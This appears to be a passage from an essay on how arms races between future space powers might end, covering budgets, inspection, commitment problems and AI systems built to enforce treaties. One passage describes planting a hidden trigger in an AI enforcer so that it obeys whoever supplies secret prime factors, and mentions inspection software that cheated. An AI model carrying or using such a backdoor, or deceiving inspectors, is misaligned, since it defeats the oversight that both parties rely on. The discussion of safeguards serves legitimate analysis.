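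Even if the group succeeds, its principles will be recommendations. Proposed wording for UNOOSA's draft preamble would make clear that they create no legally binding rights or obligations. They could still give rivals a shared standard for judging each other's conduct, as the miners' customs did before any court enforced them. But the miners could gather in an evening to deal with a rule-breaker, while enforcing the principles would be left to whichever governments could reach the Moon.

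## Whether what ended past races would work in space

If nobody can enforce rules on the Moon, a race there will have to end for other reasons. Six things helped to end earlier races or keep them from becoming wars, and AI and distance would change how well most of them work.

| What helped | Past example | Within the solar system | Between stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strained budgets | Argentina and Chile, 1902 | Could lead to a deal or to war | The same |
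| A rival's collapse | Russia's defeat by Japan, 1905 | Rarer if AI systems run the state | The same |
| New leaders | Gorbachev, 1985 | Rarer if rulers stop ageing | The same |
| Mutual vulnerability | Europe after 1963 | Strong | Weaker, because scattered colonies are hard to destroy |
| Inspection | The INF Treaty, 1987 | Workable | Reports arrive years late |
| A shared outside threat | Britain and France facing Germany, 1904 | Possible, such as an AI system nobody controls | Possible, such as a colony of Locusts |

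### Money, collapse and new leaders

Argentina and Chile stopped buying battleships when neither could easily afford them. A power whose machines copy themselves would also give something up by arming, at least while it was growing. If its factories double in number every year, each one it gives up to build a warship would have become about a thousand factories ten years later. That gives both sides a reason to put off arming, but the reason disappears when growth ends. Having to give up resources also restrains only those who want them for something else, so it would do little to restrain Locusts who enjoy building weapons.

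Expensive arms can also be a reason to fight, as in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to a kind of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models this choice. If both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. Arden and Brule each spend a fifth of their output on warships, so if both were very patient, at least one would prefer war if it destroyed less than a fifth of their combined resources. The United States never started such a war, and decades later the Soviet Union gave way.

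A rival's collapse may become less likely. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers why governments have fallen and how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, might change this. A coup succeeds when soldiers join it or stand aside. A government whose soldiers, police and workers were all loyal AI systems would not need human cooperation, and could afford to watch everyone who might rebel.

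New leaders could become rarer for the same reason. Gorbachev came to power after three elderly Soviet leaders had died within 28 months, and rulers who never aged would not be replaced this way. Ending ageing may have a limited effect by itself, since Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without it. But loyal AI soldiers would also protect dictators from many of the other threats to their rule. Permanent rulers would preserve good relations as well as bad ones. Japan, for example, kept to the Washington Treaty's limits on battleships until leaders who rejected them came to power.

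### Fear, inspection and common enemies

Mutual vulnerability should work within the solar system, where solar collectors are easy to find and hidden weapons could survive a first strike. But a power that hides its weapons also hides how strong it is. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this can cause wars both sides would rather avoid. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim of Japanese strength. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have failed.

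A power with missiles hidden among the asteroids would have the same difficulty. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These are mathematical methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A power might one day use them to prove that its missiles would survive an attack, while keeping their locations secret. This is speculative, partly because the rival would still have to trust the instruments that counted the missiles.

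Inspection would also be practical within the solar system. According to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, but this delay would hardly matter to an inspector living there. It would be harder to tell what equipment was for, since a laser that powers a factory might also destroy one. Proposals to halt the most advanced AI research already face a similar problem. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* makes the treaty's stability depend on being able to verify that everyone complies. But the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of such a treaty, admits that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

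Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels partly because both feared Germany, and the settlement strengthened their rivalry with Germany. Finnveden and colleagues think it will probably be billions of years before anyone sees another civilisation, so rivals from Earth may not have an alien enemy to unite them until then. An AI system that nobody controlled could unite them much sooner.

A shared danger does not have to be an enemy. Assadi mentions the successful campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a country that secretly kept building self-copying factories might be able to conquer its neighbours with them, which no country could have done by secretly continuing to use CFCs.

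### Why a declining power may fight now

All these restraints can fail if power shifts too quickly, because of the commitment problem. Suppose again that a war would ruin ten of Arden and Brule's 100 star systems, and that Arden's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.4 from next year. Arden could then expect 54 systems from fighting now, but at most 46 from a later peace.

Brule could try to prevent a war by letting Arden have the output of all 100 systems this year. Arden would be 46 systems better off this year than if it fought, but 8 systems worse off in every later year. It will therefore attack if it values next year's output at more than about 85 per cent of this year's. It may attack even if it is certain that Brule would never start a war because, as Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

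German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914. Russia might have promised not to use its growing strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

Powell calculates how large the shift has to be. If both sides are very patient and war would destroy a share d of everything, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

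d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a tenth of everything, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the fall must be more than 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. The same threshold applies to surprise attacks. If striking first instead of second would improve a side's chance of winning by more than the threshold, no peaceful division is safe. This is a particular danger for rivals that can reach each other's launch sites.

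A slower decline also makes an attack less likely. If Arden's decline took ten years and Brule let it have everything in the meantime, Arden would attack only if it valued each year's output at more than 98 per cent of the previous year's. But rulers who expect to live for millions of years might be far more patient. If the figure were 99.99 per cent, Arden would attack if the decline took less than about 1,600 years.

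AI could shift power within a few years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk that other states would attack to stop it from doing so.

A rising power can sometimes avoid this by giving away part of its advantage. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, a practice called compensation. Brule could likewise share the designs of its faster machines or hand over some asteroids. It would have to act before Arden attacked and be sure that Arden would not use the gift to get ahead.

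### Machines that enforce treaties

Brule cannot bind itself to be generous once it is strong. One remedy Assadi discusses is escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable and loses it by breaking the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed escrow for environmental treaties.

Suppose Brule promises to leave Arden 54 systems after the shift and keep 46. Brule could gain at least 8 more by threatening war. If it values each year's output at 95 per cent of the previous year's, the deposit must be worth at least three and a half years of its income, roughly the value of that gain. At 99 per cent, the deposit must be worth more than 17 years of income. Someone also has to hold the deposit. Automatic escrow services based on cryptography already exist, though their main users are criminals. These services can hold digital money but cannot force a fleet to leave a star system.

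The other remedy is to build an enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could design AI systems whose goal is to uphold the compromise, and give them enough weapons to do it. The enforcers would be tested in simulated crises and would supervise one another. If copies in different places learned different lessons over the centuries, they could settle their disagreements by a procedure the founders had set in advance.

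Each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the shared design. The winning program in the 2015 contest for deceptive inspection software cheated by changing how many bytes of a measurement it compared. Lennart Heim, who commented on Assadi's paper, thinks this trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. But both sides can still misunderstand what a proof guarantees.

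Some flaws would not show up in ordinary testing, however thorough. An AI system might misbehave only when it received an input that testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Brule's engineers could multiply two huge secret primes and build the enforcer to obey anyone who supplied them. The enforcer could check the primes instantly, but inspectors who did not know them could never trigger the hidden rule. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever it receives an input that could not have come up in testing, or examining its internal workings directly.

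That second safeguard requires people or other AI systems to understand what they find. Assadi warns that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code no better than we understand our brains. Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful, because many copies of an advanced AI system could divide the work of studying every part of a network. They also expect that builders who cared enough about transparency could choose designs that are easier to read, even if they cost more.

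Distance makes a hidden violation of a treaty more dangerous. Suppose a treaty freezes both sides' industries, but Brule hides a factory a millionth the size of Arden's whole industry. If the factory doubles in size every year, it will match Arden's industry in 20 years. If inspectors discover it after ten years and Arden is ten light years away, the factory will have caught up by the time Arden hears about it. The inspectors would therefore need weapons and permission to use them without first asking Arden, and a mistake could start a war before either government knew.

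Two rivals who created an enforcer able to defeat either of them would have something closer to a shared world government than a balance of power. Finnveden and colleagues make their most confident claims about an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which they think could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. In MacAskill's alternative, each side builds its own forces to obey the treaty, which avoids creating a dominant enforcer but requires much more checking.

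Enforcement therefore looks most promising before the rivals leave the solar system, while they can still watch each other's factories and send the same enforcers out with every fleet. But power may also be shifting fastest then, which would leave the least time to build an enforcement system both sides trust.

### If technology stopped changing

New inventions, from ironclads to missiles with several warheads, have repeatedly upset military balances. At technological maturity, there would be nothing left to invent. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that this would remove a main source of upheaval, and that change would slow even before then, as fewer discoveries remained. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest.

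Maturity would also reduce the danger from shifts in power. Once both sides had the same technology and had used all the resources within their borders, neither could easily outgrow the other, so neither would have reason to fear falling behind. The danger would be greatest just before that point, when the first side to make the last few discoveries might gain a brief but decisive lead.

Rivals might also disagree about whether they had reached maturity. A thousand years without a new weapon would not prove that none remained to be found, so each side would have a reason to keep looking. Stopping research early is riskier still. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation, but after an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm with guns.

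Assadi objects that once technology stood still, selection would have time to leave only one way of organising society. Suppose one way spreads 0.1 per cent a year faster than the alternatives and begins with 1 per cent of the population. After 250 years, roughly the length of the industrial age so far, its share is only about 1.3 per cent. If technology then stays the same and the advantage lasts, its share is more than 99 per cent after 10,000 years.

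People might also have less freedom to resist. Assadi observes that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could push it back down to subsistence. People struggling to survive have little to spare for anything that doesn't help them compete.

Finnveden and colleagues think this selection would mostly stop if AI systems could pursue any goal equally well, which is close to Christiano's argument about patience. A society's advantage would then depend on what it chose to spend, and a society with secure borders could spend as it liked. Its rulers would still have to decide whether to let groups inside those borders compete for land, population or office.

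### What history cannot show

Political scientists have few arms races to learn from. Of the twelve finished races on Huntington's list, three ended in an agreement. The twelve are not a random sample, since the same few countries appear repeatedly and four of the races began in the same year. Even if they were, the true share of races that end in an agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent.

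All the contestants were also human and lived on one planet. Their rulers grew old, their armies needed people who were willing to fight, and a message could nearly always reach the other side within weeks. A settlement that depended on any of these things might not survive without them. But the same differences also weaken the case for pessimism. Assadi notes that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government, so its absence is poor evidence that one could never exist. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about the fact that every past regime has eventually changed or fallen.

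No one has seen a race end permanently. The agreement on the Great Lakes has lasted 209 years, which is long for arms control but very short compared with the billions of years that a division of the stars would have to last. If such an agreement had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving 209 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. We therefore cannot tell from two centuries of success whether a settlement is permanent or will almost certainly fail.

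Small yearly chances can also favour stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent within a thousand years. That state could be a lasting division between rivals or the permanent rule of one of them.
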